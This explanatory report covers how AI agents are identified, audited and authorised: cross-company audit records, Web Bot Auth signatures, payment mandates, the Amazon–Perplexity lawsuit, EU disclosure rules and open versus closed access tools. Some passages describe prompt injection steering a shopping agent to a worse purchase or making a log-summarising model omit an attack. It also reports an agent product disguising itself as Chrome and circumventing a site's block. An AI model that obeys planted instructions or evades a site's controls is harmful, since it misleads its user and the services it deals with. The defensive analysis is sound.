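The Agent Activity Log covers only what passes through the controls that feed it. A network control may detect an encrypted connection without being able to read what the agent sent. If the recording software fails for an hour, the log could look as if the agent had been idle, so Silverlock wants companies to make such gaps explicit. His design leaves tamper protection to the storage system, for companies that need it, whereas Kasselman and colleagues require it.

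### Following a request across several organisations

A company's own log covers only what happens inside the company. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks her agent to book a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To get a refund, she has to find out which of the three agents made the mistake.

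The draft proposes four types of record for this:

| Type of record | What it contains | What it could show here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | Instructions, replies, approvals and refusals | Whether she asked for a cheap fare |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with what limits | Whether each agent passed on an economy-only limit |
| Action | What happened at the service | Which ticket the airline sold, and on whose behalf |
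| Authorization transition | How permissions changed, and what caused the change | Whether she or anyone else later allowed business class |

The mistake began with her agent if it told the agency that any class would do. If her agent passed on an economy-only limit and the agency's agent dropped it, the agency is at fault. If the limit reached the airline, the airline should have refused the booking.

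Each participant records its own part. To connect the records, the agents pass along an audit context, which includes an identifier for the whole request, a reference to the preceding event and the chain of delegation. They could send this information in the access token or in the headers of web requests. An auditor can then put the three organisations' records in order, even if no organisation saw the whole process.

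The auditor doesn't have to trust the agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the service that keeps the records to be independent of the agent, and they would check its records against the airline's. They also describe two optional safeguards. Attestation provides evidence of which program produced a record and how it was configured. A transparency log issues a receipt for each record it registers, so the airline couldn't later replace its record with a more favorable one. The draft also allows each agent's operator to store the records and exchange them with the other operators, which is simpler but requires more trust in the operators.

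None of this would help if the airline refused to record the sale, or if all the parties conspired. It also wouldn't stop the purchase, because the records are meant for establishing later what happened.

The draft's field names are still placeholders, and it is inconsistent about `sub`, one of the most important fields. In the text, `sub` is the user in any token issued for her request, but in the sample token it is the agent. Organisations would have to agree on such points before an auditor could rely on records from several of them.

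*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request to the IETF for a meeting about forming a working group. It lists OAuth and five other existing standards or practices to build on, with a data model for the records as the only entirely new part. In a message to the OAuth group, Mirja and Henk acknowledged that the work would probably depend on that group's own work on delegation, where competing proposals were already accumulating.

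The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, but the subject still got a session at the San Francisco meeting in November. Flanagan lists the session among the discussions there about identifying agents. The IETF's agenda for the session excluded presentations of particular solutions. It covered uses by consumers and by companies that set up cloud services, the auditing of audio and text, and half an hour of open discussion about the group's scope and charter.

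A session of this kind, known as a "birds of a feather" meeting, can show how much support a proposal has, but the IETF's steering group decides whether to create a working group. The architecture is an individual draft, which means no IETF group has adopted it.

### What the records expose

A log detailed enough to settle these disputes also contains a lot about the people involved. Ben's requests could show what he is working on, what he doesn't understand and how late he works. A manager could monitor him by searching for everything done on his behalf. The agent may also have read messages from colleagues who never used it. Silverlock notes that their data remains subject to privacy rules and argues that a useful log needn't capture every prompt, response and piece of reasoning.

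Access to the log needs limits as well. If the entries include passages from the payments code, anyone who can read the log can read those passages, including people who can't open the repository.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a fingerprint of a conversation and keeping the text elsewhere under stricter control. An auditor with permission to see the text could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. An outsider could guess a short message such as "approve" by calculating the fingerprints of likely messages and looking for a match, so the software should add a random value to the text before calculating its fingerprint. Even then, the registration reveals that an interaction took place and when.

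Sharing records between companies exposes more about the user and her company. An identifier that stays with a request from one company to the next also lets those companies link the user's activities, and the chain of delegation can reveal which agents and suppliers her company uses. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it, or using a different one for each service. A company could also replace the list of earlier participants with an opaque reference before a request leaves its systems. Each of these measures makes the request harder to trace for anyone without the auditor's access, including a colleague investigating a mistake.

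The volume of records is a problem even for people allowed to read them all. If an agent makes 300 tool calls in an afternoon and three components each log every call, they will produce 900 entries. Kasselman and colleagues recommend software that connects entries from different systems and looks for suspicious patterns, such as an agent gaining privileges or acting in an unexpected order. Software could also reduce the 900 entries to a short list of changes, deletions, messages sent outside the company and refused requests, with links to the full records.

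A language model could write a more readable summary of the log, but text that an attacker planted there could make the model leave out the attack, just as it could make the agent leave it out of its own report. It is safer to have ordinary software choose the entries that a person must see and to use the model only to explain them.

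## Must an agent tell outsiders what it is and whom it serves?

Colleagues can look up an agent in their company's directory, but an outside service, such as an airline or a shop, has only the request that reaches its website. The service may want to know whether the visitor is software, which agent it is, or which person it serves. It may need one of these disclosures without the others.

| Situation | That it is an agent | Which agent | Which person |
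| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated fare searches slow down an airline's site | Yes | Yes, so the airline can limit one operator and spare the rest | No |
| An agent phones a restaurant to book a table | Yes, so the person answering isn't misled | No | Only a name for the booking |
| A wine shop has to check a buyer's age | No | No | No, only proof of age |
| A concert promoter allows two tickets per buyer | No | No | No, only proof that this buyer hasn't already had two |
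| A bank receives an instruction to pay €5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bank needs all three. The wine shop and the promoter need a fact about the buyer, but most ways of proving such a fact today also reveal the buyer's name.

### How an agent signs its web requests

Web requests normally include a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program sending them, but a program can put any name there. An agent built on the same engine as Chrome has an innocent reason to call itself Chrome, because some sites display properly only in browsers they recognise. Sites also keep lists of network addresses, but a cloud company may rent the same address to one customer after another.

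Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the protocol in a September draft for an IETF working group. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. Under their draft, a request from the flight-booking agent might look like this, with the long values shortened:

```http
GET /flights/lisbon HTTP/1.1
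Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://travel.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796464800;expires=1796465100;
                 keyid="k3Qz...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:9fTb...:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the web address where the agent's operator publishes its public keys. `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers, here the airline's name (`@authority`) and the operator's address. It also shows when the signature expires, in this case after five minutes, and which key made it. The airline then does the following:

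1. It fetches the operator's key file from a fixed location on `travel.example`, unless it has a recent copy.
2. It picks the key whose fingerprint matches `keyid`.
3. It reconstructs the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with that key.
4. It checks that the signature hasn't expired.
5. It applies its own policy to the operator's address, for example by allowing 100 searches a minute.

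The airline and the operator don't need to have been in contact before. A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't prove that the operator is honest or that anyone authorised the request, and an operator with a bad reputation can move to a new address. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

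The airline has to store each key together with the address it came from. If it stored keys by fingerprint alone, a dishonest operator could visit once under its own address to get its key on file, then sign a later request with that key but write `travel.example` in the header. The airline would find the key in its files, accept the signature and blame the travel company for whatever the operator did. The travel company couldn't detect this, because the airline would never contact its site.

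Unlike a WIMSE signature, the one in the example doesn't cover the type of request, the path or the content. Anyone who captured it could attach it to a different request to the same airline until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and it lets an agent sign more of the request. If somebody steals the signing key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from the published file and wait for each site to refresh its copy.

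Some companies have adopted the protocol before it is finished. According to *web-bot-auth*, a blog guide to the protocol, OpenAI signs the requests of its Operator agent, and Google has been experimenting with signatures for its own agent. Vercel, Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business can check these signatures for the websites they serve. According to the guide, the working group was due to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, but the September document was still a working draft.

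### How a merchant checks an agent and a purchase

A shop that is about to accept a payment needs more than the address of an agent's operator. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. The signature covers the shop's name and the page, and a label in it shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The signature also includes a number that the shop should accept only once, so a captured request can't be used again.

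The shop gets the agent's public key from Visa, so a valid signature also shows that Visa has admitted the agent to its programme. The agent can also send payment information and signed details about the customer that let the shop find her existing account. A shop that receives all of this learns that the visitor is an agent, which agent it is, and whom it serves.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with a different question, namely whether the user agreed to this purchase. It records her agreement in signed documents called mandates. In the version that Google published in September 2025, there are three kinds. For the user who wants an economy flight to Lisbon in March for under €500, they might contain:

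| Mandate | Who signs it | What it contains here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent Mandate | The user, when she won't be there to approve the purchase | An economy ticket to Lisbon in March, under €500, to be bought by Friday |
| Cart Mandate | The airline, then the user | One particular flight, €420, non-refundable |
| Payment Mandate | The user | The payment and the cart it belongs to, that an agent took part, and whether she was present |

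If the user is present, the agent picks a flight and the airline signs the cart, committing itself to the price. Her phone shows her the cart, she approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, and a key on the phone signs both the cart and the payment. The airline checks that she signed the cart it offered. The card network and her bank receive the Payment Mandate, so the bank can consider the agent's involvement when it checks for fraud. If a malicious web page caused the agent to substitute a €480 ticket after she approved, her signature wouldn't match the new cart.

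The protection is weaker when she is away, because she signs the Intent Mandate in advance and the agent later chooses a flight within its limits. A hidden instruction could steer the agent to a worse flight at €495, and every signature would still be valid. A cautious airline can insist that she confirm the cart herself.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues point out in *Provable Authority* (2026) that an agent can produce a valid signature after the authority behind it has changed. Their company, ChainIT, sells a system that sets aside the money before it approves a payment, then issues a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. Helper agents that share a budget couldn't overspend it if they all had to pay through the same system.

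### Why browser agents escape these checks

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet that includes an agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes this description from a US appeals court's opinion.

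The clicks therefore happen in the user's own browser, usually from her home network address and in a session she opened with her own password. If she has a card saved at the shop, the agent can use the ordinary checkout, which doesn't require a mandate. Meunier and Major point out that most web requests, including those from people, are unsigned, so a site can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature.

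The maker of a browser agent could have it sign its requests, but a key built into every copy of the browser wouldn't stay secret for long. The maker could give each copy its own key, but that key would identify one user's browser to every site that saw it. The maker could instead keep a single key on its own servers and sign requests there. This would protect the user's privacy better, but the browser would have to contact the maker for every signature.

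*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents, including chat, browser and business products. For 21 of them, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a site could check, and six used strings and addresses that made them look like ordinary browsers. ChatGPT Agent was the only one the researchers found that signed its requests cryptographically.

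The index is based on public information and correspondence with developers, not on observations of the agents' traffic. It may therefore miss agents that identify themselves without documenting the practice, and the practices it lists may not work everywhere. It also describes products as they were at the end of 2025, before most of this year's work on Web Bot Auth.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

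Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant. Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to get around it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

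In October, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome, and in November it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Amazon said that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission, put their data at risk and made shopping on its site worse. Perplexity replied that the Assistant works for customers who have given it access to their accounts, and that a user's agent has the same permissions as the user, according to Search Engine Journal. On appeal, Perplexity also argued that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

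In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop Comet's purchases on Amazon while Amazon's case against the company continued. Higher-court stays kept the order from taking effect, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled it on 4 August.

The ruling depended on the meaning of "access". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. The judges held that the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the judges calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because Perplexity probably hadn't accessed the computers, the claim was likely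 to fail whether or not Amazon had given permission. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of people who use agents.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued for this result in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, joined. The result fits naturally with how Comet works, since the requests come from the user's computer. It may not fit an agent that runs in its maker's data centre and logs in from there, and the judges limited their decision to the facts of the case.

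The judges did not decide whether an agent must disclose what it is. They noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out.

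Amazon then changed its approach. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and showing Muse's users a notice that an unauthorised agent violates conditions they have agreed to. Constantin (2026) observes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

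Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon evidently could recognise Muse anyway, so a site may be able to block an agent that doesn't identify itself, although it risks blocking some human customers by mistake.

A contract claim shifts some of the risk to the user, because she accepted Amazon's terms and Perplexity may not have. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue Comet's users. He worries that people could face serious legal risk if they had to check for permission before visiting each site. He also sees why the law should respect a company's clear wish to keep agents out, and he doesn't expect an easy answer.

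### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. The rule does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, or to some uses in law enforcement. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

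The duty is owed to people, so if the user's agent phones a hotel or negotiates a refund by chat with an employee, the employee has to know that it is AI. If the agent loads the hotel's web page and fills in a form, it interacts with a server, and the duty doesn't seem to apply. The person who later reads the booking might count as interacting directly with the agent, but that would stretch the word "directly".

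This duty also does not require the agent to name its maker or its user, so the hotel's employee may learn only that the caller is an AI. Other laws can require more. For example, a bank must still identify its customers, whatever software they use.

### Why services ask and agent makers refuse

Website owners have practical reasons to identify agents. An agent can run hundreds of searches while a person runs one, and the owner pays for the computing. Shops look for fraud partly by watching how visitors behave, and an honest agent that fills in a form in half a second may resemble a thief's script. When an agent buys the wrong thing, the shop wants to know who should bear the cost.

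Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and respect their decisions not to take part. The comparison fits a company that takes orders from many customers and passes them on, but it fits Comet less well. A customer who uses Comet is already logged in to her own Amazon account, so using it is more like asking a friend to sit at her computer and order for her.

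Agent makers answer that sites will use identification to keep them out. The Perplexity case supports this claim, since Amazon had refused permission and would have used the identifying string to block the Assistant. Flanagan describes the commercial motive. An agent that compares prices and buys exactly what its user needs, without seeing advertisements or upgrade offers, threatens a business that depends on them. A site could also give its own agent better access than a competitor's.

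Overcharging is a related fear. An airline that knows a request comes from an agent could show a higher fare than it shows to people. Knowing the agent's instructions would help the airline even more. If it could read "under €500" in an Intent Mandate, it would have little reason to offer the €420 fare first.

Managing load and preventing fraud are good reasons to tell a site which operator a request comes from, at least when the agent sends many requests or is about to pay, but they don't justify revealing the user's name to every site where her agent compares prices. A shop may need her name to establish liability, but usually only after something has gone wrong, so it could hold a reference that an auditor or a court can trace to her. Sites would also have a stronger case for asking agents to identify themselves if they promised not to block an agent merely for competing with them, since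 an agent that identifies itself is easier to block than one that poses as Chrome.

### What an identifier can reveal about a person

An agent's requests can expose more than a browsing history does. Flanagan compares someone who visits several airline websites with someone who tells an agent to find a flight. The instructions might mention a medical condition, a price limit and a job interview she is keeping from her employer. No single company needs all of that. But if her agent uses the same identifier at the airline, the clinic and the recruiter, companies that share data could combine these details.

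Flanagan warns that this could happen even when the agent's identity doesn't include the user's. Delegation tokens that describe the user's goal would let the companies learn more. Agents also help people with disabilities use websites, and a site that notices this may learn about the disability.

Meunier and Major try to limit the problem in Web Bot Auth. They advise against tying a key to an individual and suggest tying it to a company or a role instead. If a million people use the travel company's agent and their requests all carry the same key, the airline learns very little about any one person from the signature. Someone who runs her own agent from her own web address doesn't get this protection, because the address identifies her alone. Meunier and Major accept this and recommend that agents not meant to be identified use something else.

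People can therefore either use a large company's agent and blend in with its other customers, or run their own and be recognisable everywhere. If sites admit only agents they know, people who run their own may also be blocked, and whoever keeps the list of approved agents gains considerable power.

### Proving authority without a name

Cryptography offers some ways to tell a site what it needs to know without identifying the user. The simplest is a one-time anonymous token, as in Privacy Pass, a set of standards the IETF published in 2024. Suppose the airline wants to limit searches without tracking people. The user's software generates a random number, disguises it and sends it to an issuer that knows her, such as the maker of her agent. The issuer signs the disguised number. Her software then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen.

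When the agent uses the token, the airline can check the issuer's signature and confirm that nobody has used the number before. The airline learns that the issuer vouches for the sender, but neither company can use the token to connect the search with her. If the issuer gives each customer 50 tokens a day, nobody can make more than 50 searches, which works well for limiting load. But the token can't show that she authorised a purchase of up to €500.

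A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could do this. Her agent could prove that it holds a signed permission from a bank's customer, and that the permission covers economy flights and has a spending limit of at least €420. The airline would learn neither her name nor the actual limit, so it couldn't raise the fare to match. This would still require an agreed format for such permissions and a way to check that she hasn't withdrawn them. Neither AP2 nor Visa's protocol worked this way when it was introduced.

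Personhood credentials address the promoter's problem of selling only two tickets to each buyer. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed them in a 2024 paper, *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives her one credential, which she can use under a different pseudonym at each service. One way to build this starts with a secret number, s, that stays on her phone. The issuer signs the number without seeing it. For each site, her software computes:

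pseudonym = H(s, site's name)

Because H is a hash function, the pseudonym doesn't reveal s. Her agent sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof that it was made from a number the issuer signed. She always gets the same pseudonym at the concert promoter's site, so the promoter can count her tickets even if she runs ten agents. She gets a different one at the airline's site, and the companies can't match the two pseudonyms. Adler and colleagues want this to hold even if the companies and the issuer work together.

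The credential shows that there is a person behind the agent. It doesn't show that the person approved what the agent is doing, so it has to be combined with some form of delegation. People could also sell or lend their credentials, and a ticket tout might pay a hundred strangers to use theirs. The promoter could block the pseudonyms, but would have to catch each one separately.

Issuers would also become powerful. Someone without the right documents might be unable to get a credential, and if many sites required one, she would lose access to all of them. Having several issuers reduces this risk, but a person with credentials from three of them could buy six tickets unless the promoter accepted only one issuer.

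Anonymity also ends early in many purchases. The airline needs the passenger's name for the ticket, the wine shop needs a delivery address, and her bank knows whose card the agent used. These designs are most useful while an agent is still searching and comparing prices, because sites then have the least reason to know who she is and her instructions may reveal the most about her.

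## Why are some agent-access systems released openly and others kept proprietary?

Any website can check a Web Bot Auth signature by itself, whereas Visa decides which agents may use its protocol. People could call both designs open, because the word can apply to any of these:

- the specification, the written rules that let two programs understand each other
- the code, a particular program that follows those rules, and the licence under which other people may use it
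- the governance, meaning who decides how the rules and the code change
- the running service or registry, such as the computers that relay requests or the list of approved agents

A designer can open some of these and keep the rest closed.

| System | Specification | Code | Who decides on changes | Running service or registry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitwarden's Agent Access SDK | Public | Public | Bitwarden | Anyone can run the software and connect a password manager to it |
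| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Public | Public | Maintainers from several companies; the two with a final veto work for Anthropic | Anyone can run a server; a community registry lists public ones |
| Cisco's AGNTCY Agent Identity | Public | Public | An open working group in a project that Cisco started | Anyone can run the software; Cisco also sells identity products |
| Claude Tag | No public standard | Closed | Anthropic | Anthropic only |
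| 1Password's agent products | No public standard | Closed, apart from some components | 1Password | 1Password |

Most companies that sell agent identity tools keep them proprietary. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization*, a directory updated in November 2026, lists 16 such tools, and only two, Cerbos and Teleport, have an open-source edition. The directory leaves some well-known products out of this category, including Microsoft's, so the count is only a rough guide to the market.

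### What a company gains by giving a design away

In March 2026, Bitwarden released its toolkit for passing passwords to agents under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code, even inside a closed product, as long as they keep the required notices. Bitwarden's *Shadow AI agents are already in your organization* argues that securing agents' access is a global problem and that "global problems need community-sourced solutions". The project's introductory file, *Agent Access*, invites any credential provider, which would include Bitwarden's competitors, to use the protocol.

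Kyle Spearrin, Bitwarden's founder, gives a different reason for opening the company's main product. According to TWiT's *How Bitwarden's Founder Built an Open-Source Password Manager*, he published the password manager's code chiefly to earn users' trust and didn't expect outsiders to do much of the development. Outsiders have helped anyway. A podcast listener submitted code that led Bitwarden to adopt Argon2id, a method that makes stolen password data more expensive to crack. (Bitwarden sponsors TWiT, which says nobody paid for the interview.)

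Bitwarden's choice of the Apache 2.0 licence for the toolkit fits its hope that rivals will adopt it. Bitwarden's own server has a stricter licence, the AGPL, which requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share the changes. Some of its modules for large companies are only "source-available", so people can read the code but have fewer rights to use it. A competitor might hesitate to build AGPL code into a closed password manager, but Apache 2.0 code doesn't raise this problem. Bitwarden doesn't compare the licences in its announcements, so this explanation is an inference.

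Bitwarden calls the toolkit an open industry standard, which is premature. Spearrin told TWiT that the password manager Dashlane and several AI companies were evaluating or adopting it, but Bitwarden had not yet publicly named any partners.

Bitwarden has a commercial interest in the success of its agent-access protocol. It gives individuals a free password manager and earns money mainly from companies, which often hear of it from employees who use it at home. If agents widely request passwords through the protocol, more people will have a reason to keep their passwords in a compatible vault, such as Bitwarden's. The article that argues for community solutions also recommends the company's Secrets Manager to teams.

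Anthropic's reasons for opening MCP are similar. Mike Krieger, its chief product officer, said in the Linux Foundation (2025) announcement that MCP began as an internal project to solve a problem Anthropic's own teams had. Anthropic released it in November 2024, hoping other developers would find it useful too. In December 2025, it gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after Linux and many other open-source projects. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the protocol neutral, open and community-driven (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025).

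Neutrality matters because few companies want to depend on a standard that a competitor can change at will. A vice president at Amazon Web Services said the move would let developers invest in MCP with confidence. Google's head of open-source programmes said new technology needs shared standards to be widely adopted. By the time of the donation, developers were running more than 10,000 public MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol.

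Anthropic also benefits from this, because it sells access to Claude and every new MCP server gives Claude another tool to use. Its rivals get the same servers, so the gain depends on Claude being a better or cheaper agent than theirs. Anthropic doesn't describe the donation this way, but giving away a connector can make sense for a company that earns its money from the products people connect with it.

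Cisco argues for openness, but also says that agents need an identity system built for them from the ground up, because OAuth and SAML, an older login standard, assume fixed permissions and session lengths. Its AGNTCY Agent Identity framework assigns, verifies and manages agents' credentials, and developers and researchers can join a working group to shape it. Cisco didn't name a licence or governing body when it announced the framework, but it gave the wider AGNTCY project to the Linux Foundation in July 2025.

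Cisco's criticism applies more to careless uses of OAuth than to the standard itself, which already allows short-lived tokens with narrow scopes. Cisco also has products to sell in this area. It named its own Duo, which sells login security, as one of the framework's partners, and in June 2026 it completed its purchase of Astrix Security, which helps companies keep track of agents' identities.

### Who controls MCP after the donation

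Since Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the project has been a legal entity under the Linux Foundation, whose policies cover the use of its trademarks. Contributors keep the copyright in their work, and new code and specifications normally carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Anthropic can't withdraw the versions people already have.

The new foundation's governing board decides on budgets, investments, membership and new projects. Its chair is from Amazon Web Services and its treasurer from Google, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board*. But the board doesn't decide what goes into the Model Context Protocol. When the protocol's maintainers announced the donation, they wrote that "little changes" and that the same people would continue to make the technical decisions.

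Those people work under rules that the Model Context Protocol (2025) maintainers introduced in July 2025, five months before the donation. Anyone can propose a change by opening a public issue on GitHub. Maintainers look after particular parts of the project, and a group of core maintainers meets every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. The lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers.

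MCP's two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work for Anthropic. Delimarsky, who co-wrote MCP's authorization rules and used to work at Microsoft, became a lead maintainer in April 2026, four months after the donation. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of his promotion also named Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services as a new core maintainer, a role Nick Cooper of OpenAI also holds.

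Under the current Model Context Protocol rules, positions belong to individuals and no company has a reserved seat, so Anthropic has no formal right to either lead maintainer position. But only the lead maintainers can propose amendments to the governance rules. An amendment then needs the votes of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation's approval. The other core maintainers could therefore block a change that increased the lead maintainers' power, but they couldn't propose removing the lead maintainers' veto.

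Anthropic's employees therefore still make the final decisions on the specification, though others now control the money and the trademark rules. This doesn't show that the employees favour Anthropic. The lead maintainers are expected to explain their decisions publicly, and if they made a change that suited only Claude, other companies could copy the specification and develop it separately. This is a credible threat because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all belong to the foundation and have enough engineers to do it. A split would still be difficult, since the developers of thousands of servers would have to choose which version to support.

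The Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon* reported in October 2026 that speakers at a panel in Amsterdam credited the neutral foundation with helping competitors compare notes. The panel included Soria Parra and Cooper, and the foundation wrote the report, so the report is better evidence of how participants see the arrangement than of how it works for outsiders.

### What the makers of closed products say

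Anthropic released MCP openly but has kept Claude Tag proprietary. Its article on Claude Tag's access model explains why administrators should control the agent's accounts, how they can revoke its identity and what the audit log records, but gives no reason for keeping the software closed.

Anthropic probably keeps Claude Tag proprietary because of revenue and the way the product works. It runs in a temporary environment on Anthropic's computers, and Anthropic tells administrators that they install nothing in their own network. Publishing the access software would help competitors build a similar product, while customers who ran the code themselves would still have to pay Anthropic for Claude, the proprietary model the agent needs. A hosted service is also easier to support, because Anthropic can fix a fault once for everybody instead of helping each customer install an update.

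1Password has said more about its choice, though mostly in relation to its password manager rather than its agent products. In *Open-source security* (2026), the company accepts that public code can help people find and fix faults sooner, but warns that malicious contributors can add weaknesses and that volunteers may not keep a project up to date. 1Password has published some components, such as its passkey library, and relies on outside audits, simulated attacks and rewards for people who report faults. According to its support pages, hundreds of researchers have submitted reports to the reward programme.

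1Password refuses to send passwords and keys to agents through MCP, an open standard. It says its security model requires these secrets to stay safe even when other systems are compromised. It offers an MCP server for less sensitive information, such as which applications a company uses. This policy limits where secrets can go, and 1Password could follow it as easily with open code as with closed code.

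1Password describes itself in its material on agents as the "control point" between agents and the things they need to reach. It sells the product for this, Unified Access Pro, as a separate tier for security teams, Techzine reported at its launch. This gives the company an obvious commercial reason not to publish everything a competitor would need to offer the same product, although 1Password doesn't give this as its reason.

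### Can a customer check a hosted service by reading its code?

Published source code shows what a program is meant to do, but not which program is running on somebody else's computer. When a customer asked for 1Password's code in *Open source 1Password*, an older thread on the company's forum, an employee named Ben replied that even if 1Password published everything, he wasn't sure how anyone would verify that its servers were running the same version.

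A colleague, Rick, made a similar point in *Not open source extension, do we need to trust 1Password ?* about the code that 1Password's website sends to a browser. The company could publish one version and send another. He encouraged people to inspect the code their browser receives, which is fairly readable after some reformatting.

For 93 minutes in April 2026, people who downloaded Bitwarden's command-line program through npm, a service that distributes software packages, got a malicious version. The Agent Access toolkit uses this program to open Bitwarden vaults. Bitwarden said that the attack was part of a wider incident involving Checkmarx, a security company, and that the program's real source code was intact. Reading the public code would therefore not have revealed the attack. Bitwarden found no evidence that anyone had reached customers' stored passwords, and a member of its forum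 put the number of downloads at 334.

Engineers can close part of this gap with reproducible builds, which let anyone build the program from its published source and get exactly the same file as the official download. A difference reveals tampering, provided somebody compares the files before people install the program.

A server needs a further step, because the customer can't examine the file it runs. Some processors can sign a fingerprint of the program they have loaded, which the customer can compare with the fingerprint of the published version. This method can also help with closed code. An auditor can examine one version and publish its fingerprint, and customers can then check that the server runs that version. They still have to trust the auditor's judgement, whereas with open code they could hire someone else to examine it.

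Open code is most useful for the part of a system that runs on the customer's machine. Bitwarden's toolkit encrypts a password on the user's computer before sending it through a relay, and only the agent's side can decrypt it. A user who has checked the programs at both ends doesn't need to know what the relay is running, because the relay never has the key. The relay's operator could still see when the two sides communicate, or block them from doing so.

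Claude Tag's customers can't use this method, because the agent works on Anthropic's computers and has to read the data there. Publishing the code would therefore give them less assurance than it gives Bitwarden's users. Customers can get some independent evidence from the logs of GitHub and other connected services, but those logs can't record what Anthropic's software did with the data afterwards.

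### Does publishing the code help attackers?

An attacker who has the source code can look for faults without touching the running system, and AI tools have made that search much faster. The same tools help defenders, and 1Password says they are helping people find and fix faults in open-source software faster. The advantage goes to whoever acts first, so publishing the code is riskier for a small project that takes weeks to release a fix than for one with a full-time security team.

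Keeping code secret mainly protects the code that stays on a company's servers. Attackers can reverse-engineer any program that users install, and Rick's invitation to read 1Password's browser code shows how little of that code is hidden.

The main protections for agents' access are designed to work even when an attacker knows the whole procedure. For example, the method for checking a key-bound token has been public for years, but the token is safe as long as its private key stays secret. Some details do become less useful when published. If a shop revealed exactly which behaviour its fraud checks look for, a thief's software could avoid it.

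1Password illustrates the danger with XZ, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. A hostile contributor spent about two years earning the trust of the project's overworked maintainer and added a hidden way in. This risk comes from accepting changes from strangers, so a company can avoid much of it by publishing its code but accepting few outside contributions. Openness also helped expose the attack. In 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on his test machine were slightly slow, and he could trace the cause because the files were public.

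### Open designs can still be incompatible

The strongest practical argument for a shared standard concerns the number of connections. Suppose 20 agent products need to work with 50 services. If every pair needs its own connection, developers have to build:

20 × 50 = 1,000

If they all follow one standard, each product and each service has to implement it once:

20 + 50 = 70

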